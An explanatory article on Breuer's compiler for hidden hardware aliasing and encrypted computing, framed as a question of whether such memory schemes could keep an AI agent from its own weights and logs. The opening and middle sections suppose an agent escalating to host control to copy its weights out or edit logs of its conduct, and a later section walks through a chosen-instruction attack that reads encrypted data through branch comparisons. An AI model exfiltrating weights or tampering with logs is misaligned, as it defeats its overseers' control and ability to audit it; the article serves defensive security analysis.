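# Encrypted memory and hidden address mapping: could they keep an AI model from its own weights and logs?

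## What would it mean to hide memory from an AI model?

Computer memory is a very long row of numbered cells. To read a cell, a program gives a number, called an address, and the hardware works out which cell in the memory chips it refers to. Memory encryption scrambles the contents of the cells so that they are useless to anyone without the key. Hidden address mapping conceals which cell an address leads to. In its more unusual forms, that cell changes from moment to moment, with no pattern visible from inside the program.

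Ordinary programs break on hardware like that. Peter Breuer's *Safe Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing and Encrypted Computing* (2019) showed how a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, can produce code that runs correctly on it, and extended the method to processors that compute on encrypted data. The paper is about ordinary C programs and does not discuss AI, but the idea still appeals to anyone worried about what a capable AI system might do with access to the machine it runs on. If the system obtained its own weights, the learned numbers that define a model, it could copy itself to computers its developer does not control, and if it could edit the logs of its conduct, it could remove the evidence. If hardware can make memory illegible even to the software running on it, perhaps it can make weights and logs illegible to the model. Whether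 it can depends on what a model does when it runs and on who else can access the same memory.

### From a variable name to a memory chip

A programmer who wants to keep a number writes something like x = 7, and the compiler determines where the 7 goes. For a variable that belongs to a single function, the compiler assigns a position n on the stack, a stretch of memory for the working data of whichever functions are running. It then emits an instruction to read the address equal to the stack pointer plus n. The stack pointer is a number that the processor keeps in a register, one of a few storage slots inside the chip. If the stack pointer is 8,192 and n is 8, the program reads address 8,200. For a variable that the whole program shares, the compiler chooses a fixed address before the program starts.

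The processor passes that number to the memory management unit (MMU), hardware that looks up which location in real memory it currently refers to. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* describes the usual arrangement. Memory is divided into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and a set of page tables records which block of real memory each page of addresses maps to. For example, address 8,200 is 8 bytes into page 2, counting from zero. If the tables map page 2 to block 7 of real memory, the chips receive a request for address 28,680, which is 8 bytes into block 7.

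Breuer calls the number that the program uses the logical address, and the place in the chips the physical location. Linux programmers call the same number a virtual address and use "logical address" only for a special range inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

This everyday translation already hides much of memory from a program. Each process has its own page tables, so the address 8,200 normally leads to different cells in different programs, and neither of two programs has an address that leads into the other's private memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains that a program causes a page fault if it tries to access a page it has no right to, and the kernel usually terminates it. The kernel can also move a page, or write it to disk when memory runs short, without the program losing track of its data, because the kernel updates the tables to match.

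But the kernel writes those tables, so anyone with full privileges on the machine can look up where everything is and read it. That includes an administrator and an intruder who has compromised the operating system, and both count as the operator here.

With hardware aliasing, one logical address reaches different physical locations at different times, and no table corrects this. Programs rely on an address always leading to the same location, so Breuer's compiler makes the program repeat exactly the same address calculation whenever it returns to a value.

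### Keys and ciphertexts

Encryption uses a key, a secret number, to turn readable data (the plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. Schemes differ in what happens when the same data comes round twice. With invented ciphertexts, encrypting the number 123 twice under one key might give:

```
deterministic:   123 → 7f3a    then    123 → 7f3a
one-to-many:     123 → 7f3a    then    123 → c09e
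```

Deterministic encryption always produces the same ciphertext from the same data and key (and, in encrypted memory, the same location). With one-to-many encryption, the same value can have many ciphertexts, all of which decrypt to it. Someone who can see the ciphertexts but not decrypt them can therefore detect repeated values under deterministic encryption. If a cell holds 7f3a on Monday, something else on Tuesday and 7f3a again on Wednesday, the watcher learns that the old value has come back. If the watcher ever finds out what 7f3a stood for, they can recognize that value whenever 7f3a reappears in that cell.

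Cryptographers define what it means to hide a message with a game, which the blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* describes. An attacker picks two messages of equal length, an opponent encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if every practical attacker's chance of winning is at most negligibly above one half, the chance from blind guessing. The attacker may also obtain encryptions of any messages they like. If the scheme is deterministic, so that the same message always encrypts to the same result, the attacker can win every round by having both messages encrypted and checking which result matches. A scheme can prevent this by mixing random bits or a counter that never repeats into each encryption.

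When the encrypted item is an address, the cure brings a new problem. In Breuer's example a program writes x at address 123, and the MMU, which has no key, receives the encrypted form 0x123456789a. Later the program reads from address 123. This time the processor may produce an alternative encryption, 0xa987654321, and the MMU goes to another cell and returns some unrelated y. One-to-many encryption has produced hardware aliasing by itself, which is how a paper about awkward memory addressing comes to be about secrecy as well. (The "deterministic" in Breuer's title refers to addressing that repeats exactly when the program repeats a calculation. It has nothing to do with deterministic encryption.)

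### Where a model's data sits

A running model's data is held in more than one place. The inference server, the machine and software that run the model, pairs ordinary processors with accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) presents a reference design drawn up for the US standards agency NIST. In that design, high-bandwidth memory used alongside the accelerators holds the model's parameters during use, and a separate storage zone with several tiers holds the data that has to last.

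The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the usable memory of one B200 accelerator at 183 gigabytes, so holding those weights would take at least eleven accelerators.

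Copies of the weights also exist elsewhere. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, cloud storage holds the weights in encrypted form, but a plaintext version exists at the end of ordinary training until someone destroys it, and a careless backup can defeat the encryption. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Even a well-kept server routinely makes copies. When Linux reads a file in the usual way, it leaves the contents in main memory to avoid reading them from the disk again.

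Activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, usually stay in accelerator memory only briefly before new ones overwrite them. They last only if somebody saves them in ordinary files, for instance to study the model's internals.

The attention cache lasts longer. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token draws on two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", that every layer computed for each earlier token. These keys are unrelated to cryptographic keys. Servers store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *Adaptive Multi-Objective Tiered Storage Configuration for KV Cache in LLM Service* (2026) puts their size at several to hundreds of kilobytes per token. At 100 kilobytes per token, a session of 200,000 tokens takes up 20 gigabytes. When accelerator memory fills, the overflow goes to the server's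 main memory, then to local disks or to storage on other machines. *LMCache* (2025) describes software that moves the cache between these tiers. *Gandalf* (2026) uses two one-day traces of coding-agent traffic to estimate that 81 to 240 terabytes of new cache are generated a day, with as much as 8.6 terabytes in active use at the peak. Since the cache is computed from the conversation, solid-state drives hold, in another form, much of what users and agents wrote.

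Logs end up farthest from the model. The server software and the systems around it record requests, outputs and tool calls, and operators generally collect these records in a central place. The high-performance computing layout that Guo and Tomlinson start from puts auditing and system monitoring in a management zone separate from the machines that do the computing.

A scheme that rearranges addresses inside one machine's memory does not affect copies on disks or in other systems. By default, data in the machine's memory has no protection from the operator. Asad and Grunseid list the prompt, the generated tokens, the attention cache and the weights as plaintext in host memory, where the host operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, or someone with physical access can read them. The industry addresses this exposure with trusted execution environments, which are parts of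 a chip that isolate a program and encrypt its memory.

### Who or what does the reading

The inference program has to read the weights to multiply them with the input, so it can't run the model if the weights are hidden from it entirely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights, and that cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for inference at this scale.

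When a model produces text, the compiled inference program issues the memory addresses and reads the weights, not the model itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program in their protected environment as a generic "model loader and invoker", which contains none of the model owner's secrets and can serve many different models. The model is the data the program loads. The input does have some influence on which memory cells the program reads. Each token selects a row in a table of weights, and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of weights for each token, the activations select the blocks. But the output is still a choice of next token. If a user asks a chatbot what address 8,200 contains, it will produce a plausible string without the machine looking up that address.

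A model can act through tools, for example by running commands or calling other programs, when the software around it treats some of its output as instructions. Such a model is called an agent. A command that an agent writes typically runs as its own process, with its own page tables. The process requests files by name and services over the network, and it gets whatever its permissions allow. If those permissions cover the storage that holds the weights, the storage system delivers the file, and the process doesn't need to know where the weights are in memory. If they don't, ordinary address translation already keeps the process out of the inference program's memory.

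An attacker who controls the host can bypass all that by reading main memory directly, rewriting page tables and copying disks. The attacker might be an outsider, a rogue employee or the agent itself, if it has found a way from its own limited process to full privileges. Confidential computing, the practice of running workloads inside trusted execution environments, is designed for this case, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the adversary controls everything outside the protected environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise presents keeping weights encrypted during use as a defence against attackers who have already broken into the servers. Breuer's encrypted processor is a similar defence, since the memory it uses holds no key and an observer sees only ciphertext. If hidden addresses can help against an AI system, the most natural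 case to examine is an agent that has gained control of the host.

### Secret, intact, or there when needed

"Protected" can mean several things, and the answer may differ for each. The usual division, found in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, is into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorized restrictions on who may see information, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A system can provide one without the others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blockchains, which keep running under very hostile conditions but do not by themselves keep anything confidential. A trusted execution environment, by contrast, can conceal both a program and its data.

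The main worry with weights is confidentiality. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the theft may go unnoticed because the original stays in place. With logs, tampering is a greater worry than disclosure. An agent that reads its own log may learn which of its actions drew attention, but one that alters or deletes entries defeats the purpose of keeping a log.

Secrecy does not prevent tampering, because someone who cannot read a memory cell may still be able to overwrite it with garbage or restore an older ciphertext. Asad and Grunseid therefore treat integrity as a separate property of trusted execution environments, in which the hardware detects replayed, corrupted or remapped memory. Secrecy can also make data unavailable to the defender, and a log that investigators cannot open is not much more useful than one that an intruder has deleted.

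### What people have published

The question is whether hidden address mapping, with or without encrypted computing, could hide weights, activations or logs from the inference program, from an agent with tools, or from whoever controls the host, and in which of these senses. Nobody appears to have published an attempt. Breuer's follow-up, *Safe and Chaotic Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing* (2019), covers only compilation and how hard it is to work out a programmer's intention from a record of the running program. A repeat search of preprints for uses of the technique on AI weights found only Breuer's own papers and general work on weight security, but the search was narrow and would have missed patents and unpublished company work.

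The closest current proposals rely on isolation instead of hidden addresses, so an attacker may know where the weights are and still have no way to reach them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, perform all computation on them internally, and expose only a minimal interface for requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole facilities built on strict partitioning and one-way data links. Any case for hidden addresses has to start from Breuer's account of how the compiler works, which was written for a different purpose.

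## How can a program run correctly when one address leads to different places?

Two encodings of address 123 can lead to different memory cells, as in the example from Breuer's *Chaotic Compilation for Encrypted Computing* (2019). If a program writes through one encoding and reads through the other, it gets the wrong data back. It can't detect the mistake by comparing the two addresses, because the processor compares their numerical values, which are equal. Only the memory hardware treats them as different places, because it uses the raw bits.

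Programmers are more used to the opposite problem, software aliasing, where two different addresses lead to the same cell. For example, two programs that share a block of memory may each use a different address for it, and a change made by one is then visible to the other. Breuer and Bowen (2013), in *Certifying Machine Code Safe from Hardware Aliasing*, compare software aliasing to one servant with two masters, and hardware aliasing to identical twins serving one master. The master can't tell the twins apart, and may give a letter to one and later ask the other for it.

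### Broken arithmetic and the danger of adding zero

Hardware aliasing can also occur without encryption. Breuer and Bowen describe small embedded systems in which memory takes 64-bit addresses but the processor does only 40-bit arithmetic. The remaining 24 address lines may carry whatever happens to be in a register, and the memory chips use those lines even though the processor's arithmetic does not.

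*Safe and Chaotic Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing* gives the stranger example of a Mars lander whose processor computes 1 + 1 = 3 after cosmic ray damage. Nobody can replace the chip, but engineers can rewrite the software so that 2 and 3 count as the same number. To keep sums consistent, 0 and 1 must also count as the same number, as must 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on. The lander's arithmetic is then usable again, though with half as many distinct numbers.

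In the memory chips, cells 4 and 5 are still separate. A program that stores a value at 4 and later returns to what its arithmetic treats as the same address may arrive at 5. Even adding zero can cause this. Since 0 and 1 are now the same number, an instruction to add zero to address 4 may physically add 1. The address is unchanged in the program's arithmetic, but it now leads to another cell.

### Three conditions

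If the cell behind an address changed at random each time, no compiler could help. Breuer's method is for hidden deterministic aliasing, which looks arbitrary from inside the program but satisfies three conditions:

1. Copying an address copies its bits exactly, so the copy leads to the same cell as the original.
2. Repeating exactly the same sequence of operations produces exactly the same bits, and so leads to the same cell.
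3. Addresses that differ as numbers never have the same bits, so they never lead to the same cell.

On the lander, cells 4 and 5 belong to one logical address and cells 6 and 7 to the next. A program may fail to retrieve a value if it writes to cell 4 and then reads cell 5, but it can't accidentally overwrite the value at the next address, because no cell belongs to both addresses.

One reason to expect the second condition to hold is that a damaged circuit can still behave consistently. *Safe and Chaotic Compilation* argues that even a wire with no definite voltage will usually give the same reading when the same circuit tests it in the same way, and that truly random faults are rare. That is plausible for permanent damage, but a loose contact that connects only intermittently would make the method fail.

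The designers of an encrypted processor decide whether repeating a calculation gives the same bits. Breuer's prototype attaches to each number extra bits that affect memory access but not arithmetic. It computes a result's extra bits by hashing the inputs, which means putting them through a fixed scrambling function. Different calculations that produce 123 therefore tend to give it different extra bits, but repeating the same calculation always gives the same ones. If the processor chose new random bits for every result instead, the compiled programs would stop working.

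The compiler has no information about which cell any address leads to, except that repeating the same steps leads to the same cell. It arranges the program so that this is enough for it to run correctly. This gives the program dependable access to all of its own data, but does not by itself keep anything secret. According to the paper's record, a revised version of the aliasing half of *Safe Compilation for Encrypted Computing* (Breuer and Pickin, 2019) appeared at a workshop on faults in the interaction of software and hardware, which fairly describes the problem the technique solves.

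### Getting the stack pointer back

The program needs a few addresses that it can always calculate again in the same way. It can't just save a copy of every address it writes to and use the copy for reading, because each copy is stored at an address that the program would also have to save. Most of the addresses it can recalculate start from the stack pointer, so the compiler has to make that register reliable before anything else.

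Suppose a function needs 32 words of working space (a word is the unit of data the processor handles at once, and each address here holds one). Compilers normally produce something like this, with sp for the stack pointer:

```
sp = sp − 32       make room on the stack
...                the body of the function
sp = sp + 32       give the room back
return
```

On ordinary hardware, subtracting from the stack pointer (sp) and then adding the same amount back restores its original value. With hardware aliasing, the result is the right number but may be represented by different bits. The calling function locates its variables by their offsets from sp, so it may then find other data in their place.

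The remedy is to copy the stack pointer at the start and copy it back at the end. The copy goes into another register, the frame pointer (fp):

```
fp = sp            keep an exact copy
sp = sp − 32
...
sp = fp            restore it without arithmetic
return
```

The widely used GNU C compiler already produces this kind of code when the programmer turns off the optimization that removes the frame pointer.

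It is not quite enough, though. The function that made the call was using fp for its own copy, and the new function has just overwritten it. So each function begins by storing the caller's fp on the stack, one word below the caller's stack pointer, and takes 33 words instead of 32 to leave space for it:

```
memory[sp − 1] = fp       save the caller's copy
fp = sp
sp = sp − 33
...
sp = fp
fp = memory[sp − 1]       recover the caller's copy
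return
```

Copying restores the original bits of sp, so sp − 1 is the same calculation as on the first line and leads to the same cell. This works however deeply the function calls are nested, because each function stores its caller's copy in its own part of the stack.

Variables are then easy to handle. If the compiler has placed x at position n, every read and write of x uses the address sp + n. The load and store instructions do this addition themselves, so the program can't avoid it, but it is the same addition every time. For a variable that the whole program shares, at a fixed address a, the instruction adds a to a fixed base value, nominally 0, held in a register. The result may have different bits from a, but this does no harm because the program always uses the result of a + 0 and never uses a directly.

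None of this disguises the variables. Anyone who can read the machine code sees the same n wherever the program uses x.

### Reaching an element of an array

An array is a row of values that a program selects by number, and the number is often unknown until the program runs. Ordinary code finds element i of an array by adding i to the array's starting address. But a program can compute i = 5 as 2 + 3, as 6 − 1, or by counting up from zero, and under hardware aliasing the results may be represented by different bits. Adding them to the starting address could then lead to different cells, only one of which holds the value.

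Breuer's compiler therefore never uses i to calculate the address. It uses i only in comparisons. For an array of eight elements, numbered 0 to 7, the simple version works through them in order:

```
is i equal to 0?   if so, read a[0] at its own fixed address
is i equal to 1?   if so, read a[1] at its own fixed address
...
is i equal to 7?   if so, read a[7] at its own fixed address
```

The tests compare numbers rather than the bits that represent them, so any version of 5 matches at the sixth test. The program then adds a constant k to the stack pointer to get the start of the array, and reads the word 5 places further on. Both constants, k and 5, are part of the compiled program. Every access to element 5 uses this same pair of instructions, however the program computed the 5. Writing works the same way, with a store instead of a load.

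Element 5 costs six comparisons here, element 0 costs one and element 7 costs eight. If the program uses all eight equally often, the average is 4.5. A binary tree, which halves the range with each comparison, does better. For i = 5 it goes:

```
is i below 4?   no, so it is 4, 5, 6 or 7
is i below 6?   yes, so it is 4 or 5
is i below 5?   no, so it is 5: read a[5] at its own fixed address
```

Each of the eight elements now takes three comparisons. In general, the number of comparisons in the one-by-one version grows in proportion to the number of elements. With the tree it grows with the logarithm, so doubling the array adds one comparison.

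| Elements in the array | One by one, average | One by one, worst case | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 512.5 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 524,288.5 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Ordinary hardware needs no comparisons at all, only one addition, however long the array is. *Safe and Chaotic Compilation* calls the slower access an engineering compromise. The tree also saves time without saving space. Only three comparisons run in the example, but the program has to contain all seven that might run, and a separate set of instructions for each of the eight elements. For an array of a million elements, the code for one access has a million endings. (What this would mean for the very large arrays in a neural network is a matter for a later section.)

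All this assumes the compiler knows the array's size, but C also allows arrays whose size is set only when the program runs. The compiler can't write out a test for each element of these in advance, so it produces a loop that counts d up from 0, compares i with d each time, and reads element d when they match. The code is short, but it calculates addresses differently. It reaches element 5 by adding 1 five times, while the other version adds 5 once, and the two addresses may have different bits. A value written through one version could then be missing when the program looks for it through the other. So if a program contains even one array of this kind, the compiler uses the loop for every array.

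### Pointers need a declared range

C programs constantly use pointers, which are variables that hold addresses. A program can move a pointer forwards or backwards, copy it, store it in an array and follow it to another pointer. Breuer says a programmer could specify by hand exactly which form of each address to use, but only in simple programs. With arrays of pointers to further arrays of pointers, this method stops working and programs fail, often silently.

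The compiler handles a pointer p much like an index. It compares p with the address of each element p might point to, and when it finds a match, it uses that element's fixed address. The comparison again ignores the bits, so it doesn't matter how the program moved p into position.

But the compiler has to know which elements to compare p with. Breuer's version of C therefore asks the programmer to name an array that p will always point into:

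```
int *p restrict a
```

With the eight-element array, that again means at most eight comparisons, or three with a tree. If the programmer names no array, the compiler has to assume that p might point anywhere. With 32-bit addresses there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and even a single four-byte instruction for each would take up 17 gigabytes. *Safe and Chaotic Compilation* puts the code size at "gigabytes for a line of source code". A tree would reduce the number of comparisons executed to 32, but the program would still need nearly all of the code.

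*Safe and Chaotic Compilation* plays down the burden on the programmer, saying that the meaning of the language stays the same and that the adapted program is still valid in unmodified C, so the programmer can check it there. Breuer (2019), in *Compiled Obfuscation for Data Structures in Encrypted Computing*, more directly calls the restriction "a limitation with respect to the standard". Both descriptions are right, because many valid C programs need adapting before they will work, though they are still valid C afterward.

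The usual change is to set up one large shared array for each kind of object, allocate every object of that kind from it, and declare that the pointers range over it. If the array belongs to one function, the programmer can instead define the functions that use it inside that function. The compiler then passes them the outer function's frame pointer in a register, and they use it to reach the outer function's variables by a repeatable calculation. Either way, someone must understand the program well enough to say where each pointer can point, and the compiler relies on what they say.

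### Data that is longer or shorter than a word

A record in C groups several named values, such as x.a and x.b. Programs often refer to these values by name in one place and treat the whole record as an array of words in another. If the two kinds of access calculated addresses differently, they could reach different cells. The compiler avoids this by treating every record as an array of words and translating each name into a position in it.

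Long numbers have a similar problem. A double-precision number takes up two 32-bit words, and many processors have an instruction that fetches both at once from the address of the first. On the damaged lander, the first address might come out as 4. Adding 1 has to give 6 or 7, because 4 and 5 are the same number there. If the instruction fetches cells 4 and 5 but the rest of the program keeps the second word in cell 6, half the fetched number is wrong. *Safe and Chaotic Compilation* concludes that the compiler should generally avoid such instructions, although they are safe in a program that never handles the two words separately.

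Text has the opposite problem, since a character needs only a quarter of a 32-bit word. Ordinary machines pack four characters into each word and give each character its own address. Under hardware aliasing, it is safer to fetch whole words and extract the characters by arithmetic. To get character 6, counting from zero, the program divides 6 by 4, which gives 1 with remainder 2. It fetches word 1 by the usual array method, divides it by 256 twice, then divides by 256 again and keeps the remainder. Breuer's prototype avoids this by storing only one character in each word, so text takes up four times as much memory.

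### The approach Breuer abandoned

Breuer and Bowen had tried a faster approach earlier, in *Avoiding Hardware Aliasing* (2014). They checked that existing machine code calculated each address in exactly the same way when it wrote a value and when it next read it. In their 2013 paper, such a check goes through a program instruction by instruction, noting what kind of address each register holds and which positions the program has already written to. A read passes only if it uses a position that an earlier write used.

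To keep the calculations consistent, the 2013 method sorts rows of data into two types. The program must reach each element of an "array" by adding a single fixed number to the starting address s, and each element of a "string" by moving along in equal steps. To read the element two places along, the program calculates s + 2 for an array and s + 1 + 1 + 0 for a string, where the final 0 comes from the load instruction. If a program jumps ahead by 2 and then reads, it calculates s + 2 + 0, which matches neither, so the check rejects it.

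The rules kept array access fast, since reaching an element still took a single addition, but they were hard to use. The 2013 version could not handle arrays that contained pointers, and a person had to confirm that the checker had interpreted the machine code sensibly. *Safe and Chaotic Compilation* calls the 2014 proposal "too delicate for practice". Programmers had to choose a type for every array, and nobody had proved that deeply nested pointers would stay consistent. Real programs also step backwards through arrays about as often as forwards, and converting them to one permitted direction made them far too slow. The comparisons in the 2019 method take longer on each access, but they work however the program calculates an index or a pointer.

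### The prototype

The 2019 method exists as working software. The project page on SourceForge (2017) has a C compiler and the tools to link its output and run it on a virtual machine, a simulated processor. According to *Safe and Chaotic Compilation*, the compiler handles all of standard C except the functions setjmp and longjmp, which let a program jump out of several nested function calls at once. One of Breuer's tests is a 22,000-line suite that checks floating-point arithmetic.

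Breuer's record of a smaller test, which finds prime numbers, includes a write to element 7 of an array. The address sent to memory has the value −6 (this stack starts at the top of memory and grows downwards) and the extra bits −712377144. When the program later reads element 7, it adds the same two constants to the stack pointer, so it gets the same address with the same extra bits and retrieves the value it stored. With any other extra bits, −6 would have led to another cell.

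These runs are good evidence that the compiler's logic is sound, but they don't prove it for every C program, and at least the early runs used no real encryption. In a note accompanying the compiler files, Breuer (2017) describes the encryption as "currently virtual". The simulator prints a label around each value to mark it as encrypted, but the value itself is still readable.

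## What does encrypted computing add, and what has been proved about it?

Breuer's compiler makes programs work on memory that behaves oddly, but it hides nothing from someone who can read that memory. Encrypted computing adds secrecy by running the program on a processor that keeps inputs, outputs and intermediate values encrypted, so the operator can follow every step but sees only ciphertext.

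### A processor with two modes

Ordinary processors run users' programs in a restricted user mode and the operating system in a privileged one. The encrypted processor has the same two modes, but in user mode it works on encrypted data. In privileged mode it works as usual, on unencrypted data and with access to every register and all of memory. The protection doesn't depend on keeping the operator out, because an operator who looks into a user's registers finds ciphertext. So would an AI agent that had taken over the host.

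The arrangement is workable because an operating system seldom needs to decrypt the data it handles. For example, it can save a user's result to disk as ciphertext. *The Secret Processor Will Go to the Ball*, by Breuer, Bowen and colleagues, reports that about fifty applications ran correctly this way on a simulated processor.

The key sits inside the chip, and no instruction can read it. The manufacturer can install it, or the user can upload it through a circuit that sets up a shared secret key even when others can see the exchange. The user compiles and encrypts the program on their own computer, sends it with encrypted inputs, and decrypts the output. New inputs require a new compilation. Breuer thinks continuous running may become feasible later, but the security analysis does not cover it.

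In Breuer's own design, the KPU (Krypto Processing Unit), each ciphertext is 128 bits long and contains a 32-bit number plus padding, encrypted with AES. The chip decrypts numbers at the start of a run of arithmetic steps and encrypts the result at the end, so plaintext exists briefly in its circuits. A second, hidden set of registers holds this plaintext, and the hardware swaps the two sets whenever the mode changes, which keeps the plaintext away from privileged software. Tsoutsos and Maniatakos, in *HEROIC*, object to processors that decrypt internally, because someone who can eavesdrop on the circuits or extract the key can bypass the protection. Breuer's claims don't cover that attacker, because they are only about what software can observe.

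### Why nothing decrypts the addresses

Programs calculate addresses like any other number, so on this processor the addresses are encrypted too. If the chip decrypted each address just before sending it to memory, the operator could use that step to decrypt anything. For example, the operator could copy a user's encrypted salary, use it as the address in a load instruction, and watch which memory cell the chip reads. A read from cell 52,000 would show that the salary is 52,000.

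If the memory unit does the decryption instead, an attacker with physical access could steal the memory chips, which might contain keys or plaintext. Memory access is also faster when it doesn't involve decryption.

The memory therefore receives the 128-bit ciphertext itself as an address. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible ciphertexts, far more than any machine has memory cells, so the translation hardware assigns each new one to the next free cell and records the pairing in a table. Ordinary hardware can translate a whole page of addresses with one table entry, but here each address needs its own because neighbouring addresses encrypt to unrelated numbers. The compiler adds instructions that delete entries the program no longer needs. Even so, Breuer and colleagues expect the table to become a bottleneck for programs too large to fit in the processor's cache, its small store of recently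 used data.

Different ciphertexts of one address therefore lead to different cells, which is the aliasing that the compiler already handles.

### How division gives the data away

Encrypting everything is not enough, because the operator can have the processor compute on stolen ciphertexts. Dividing any encrypted nonzero number by itself gives an encrypted 1. Adding that to itself gives an encrypted 2, and repeated doubling gives 4, 8 and so on. By adding these together, the operator can make an encryption of any number they want to plant in the user's data.

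To read data, the operator also needs comparisons. A conditional branch either jumps or doesn't, and the operator can see which. With encrypted powers of two to compare against, an unknown number gives up one binary digit at a time. If the number is 11, it goes:

```
is it at least 8?   yes, so subtract 8    digit 1
is it at least 4?   no                    digit 0
is it at least 2?   yes, so subtract 2    digit 1
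is it at least 1?   yes                   digit 1
```

The digits 1011 are 11 in binary. A 32-bit number takes 32 comparisons. Breuer credits this "chosen instruction attack" to a 2016 paper by Rass and Schartner.

Removing the division instruction would not help much. Programs that divide would then need a software routine for it, and the operator could use that routine. Programs also tend to contain many 1s, so the operator could try assuming that each ciphertext in turn stands for 1. Other operations have predictable results too. Subtracting a number from itself always gives zero, and so does doubling any 32-bit number 32 times.

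### Instructions with secret constants

The answer is to change the instructions. Breuer, Bowen and colleagues, in *On Obfuscating Compilation for Encrypted Computing*, set four conditions:

1. Each instruction is a black box, with no intermediate state that anyone can observe.
2. It reads and writes data in encrypted form.
3. It contains encrypted constants that let the compiler shift its inputs and outputs by any amount.
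4. No ciphertext can serve both as a constant in an instruction and as data in a register or memory.

Division, for instance, becomes:

```
result = (x − k1) ÷ (y − k2) + k0
```

An operator who enters the same number for x and y no longer gets 1, because the result depends on three constants that the operator can't read. The operator can't supply new constants without the key, and the fourth condition rules out using captured data instead. *Chaotic Compilation for Encrypted Computing* tightens that condition so that a constant taken from one kind of instruction also fails in another kind, or in a different position.

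The proof that this works imagines adding 7 to every number in a running program. Here is a small program before and after:

```
original                  shifted
x = 1                     x = 8
x = x + 3    gives 4      x = x + 3    gives 11
is x < 10?   yes          is x < 17?   yes
```

The operator sees the same instructions, the same jump and unreadable ciphertexts in both cases. Any method of inferring x from this evidence must give the same answer for both programs, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Multiplication and division can also work with the shift if the compiler adds 7 to each of their constants. Breuer and colleagues conclude that the operator can't write a chosen value either, because that would require knowing what a ciphertext stands for, which amounts to reading it.

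That means the operator can't be certain of a value, but could still guess which values are likely. People often use small numbers in programs, so x = 1 is a much better guess than x = 8.

### Chaotic compilation

The compiler removes those odds by choosing the shifts at random. With chaotic compilation, every compilation of a program produces the same instructions in the same order, with the same loops and branches, but with different encrypted constants and different data beneath the encryption. Each value differs from the intended one by an offset that only the user knows. To compute 2 + 3, the program might work with these numbers:

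| | Intended value | Offset | Value beneath the encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Second input | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Result | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The compiler picks the offset of 25 at random and then calculates the constant for the addition instruction, which is 25 − 40 − 10 = −25. The processor calculates 42 + 13 − 25 = 30. The user decrypts the 30 and subtracts 25 to get 5.

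If the offset is equally likely to be any 32-bit number, so is the value in the register, whatever value the programmer intended. The source code of one of Breuer's test programs contains only the constants 0 and 1, but the compiled version has constants such as −86921031 and −327157853 and still returns the right answer, 13.

Addresses get the same treatment. As before, a variable sits at position n from the stack pointer, sp. The stack pointer's register now holds sp + δ, where δ is its current offset, and the compiler chooses another random number, Δ, to go into the load instruction in place of n. Breuer gives this sequence for reading the variable:

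```
r = register sp + k        where k = n − δ − Δ
load from address r + Δ
```

Written out in full, the address is:

```
(sp + δ) + (n − δ − Δ) + Δ  =  sp + n
```

Both random numbers cancel. For example, if sp is 8,192, n is 8, δ is 500 and Δ is −70, then k is −422. The register holds 8,692, the first instruction reduces that to 8,270, and the load adds −70 to reach 8,200. The memory receives one particular ciphertext of 8,200. As long as the program repeats the calculation with the same constants, it produces the same ciphertext and reaches the same memory cell.

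The compiler chooses new values of δ and Δ whenever the program writes to a variable. The new Δ changes the calculation and therefore the ciphertext of the address, so the value goes into a different cell, and later reads use that cell until the next write. The slow array method from the previous section produces separate code for each element, so the compiler can also give each element its own offset.

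True-or-false tests need further protection because an operator can tell an equality test from an inequality test by trying it on many random pairs of numbers. Two random numbers are almost never equal, so a test that usually succeeds must be a test for inequality. The compiler therefore computes either each true-or-false expression in the source code or its opposite, choosing at random with equal probability. The operator can still find out which test the machine is running, but not which one the programmer wrote.

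### How much the compiler can vary

Breuer measures the variation by the entropy of the trace T, the record of the instructions a program executes and the values it writes. The entropy is roughly the number of bits free to change from one compilation to the next. It is defined as the average of −log<sub>2</sub> p(T) over all possible traces, where p(T) is the probability of trace T, and is written H. One offset chosen with equal probability from 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities contributes 32 bits.

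Two theorems follow. The first says that the entropy of a trace is the sum of the entropies of all the instructions in it that write something, counting each instruction once. Breuer also gives this as a formula for a 32-bit machine:

```
H = 32 × (n + m) bits
```

Here n is the number of different arithmetic instructions that write, and m is the number of input words. A program with two inputs and three additions has 160 bits of entropy. The second theorem is that the entropy is greatest when the compiler varies each of these instructions as freely as it can, making every possible value equally likely.

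Repeating the three additions a thousand times in a loop adds no bits after the first pass, because the compiled program already fixes the constants. Copying adds none either, because the copy has the same ciphertext as the original and the operator can see that they match. The load sequence contains two adjustable constants, but choosing one determines the other, so *Safe and Chaotic Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing* counts at most 32 bits for the pair.

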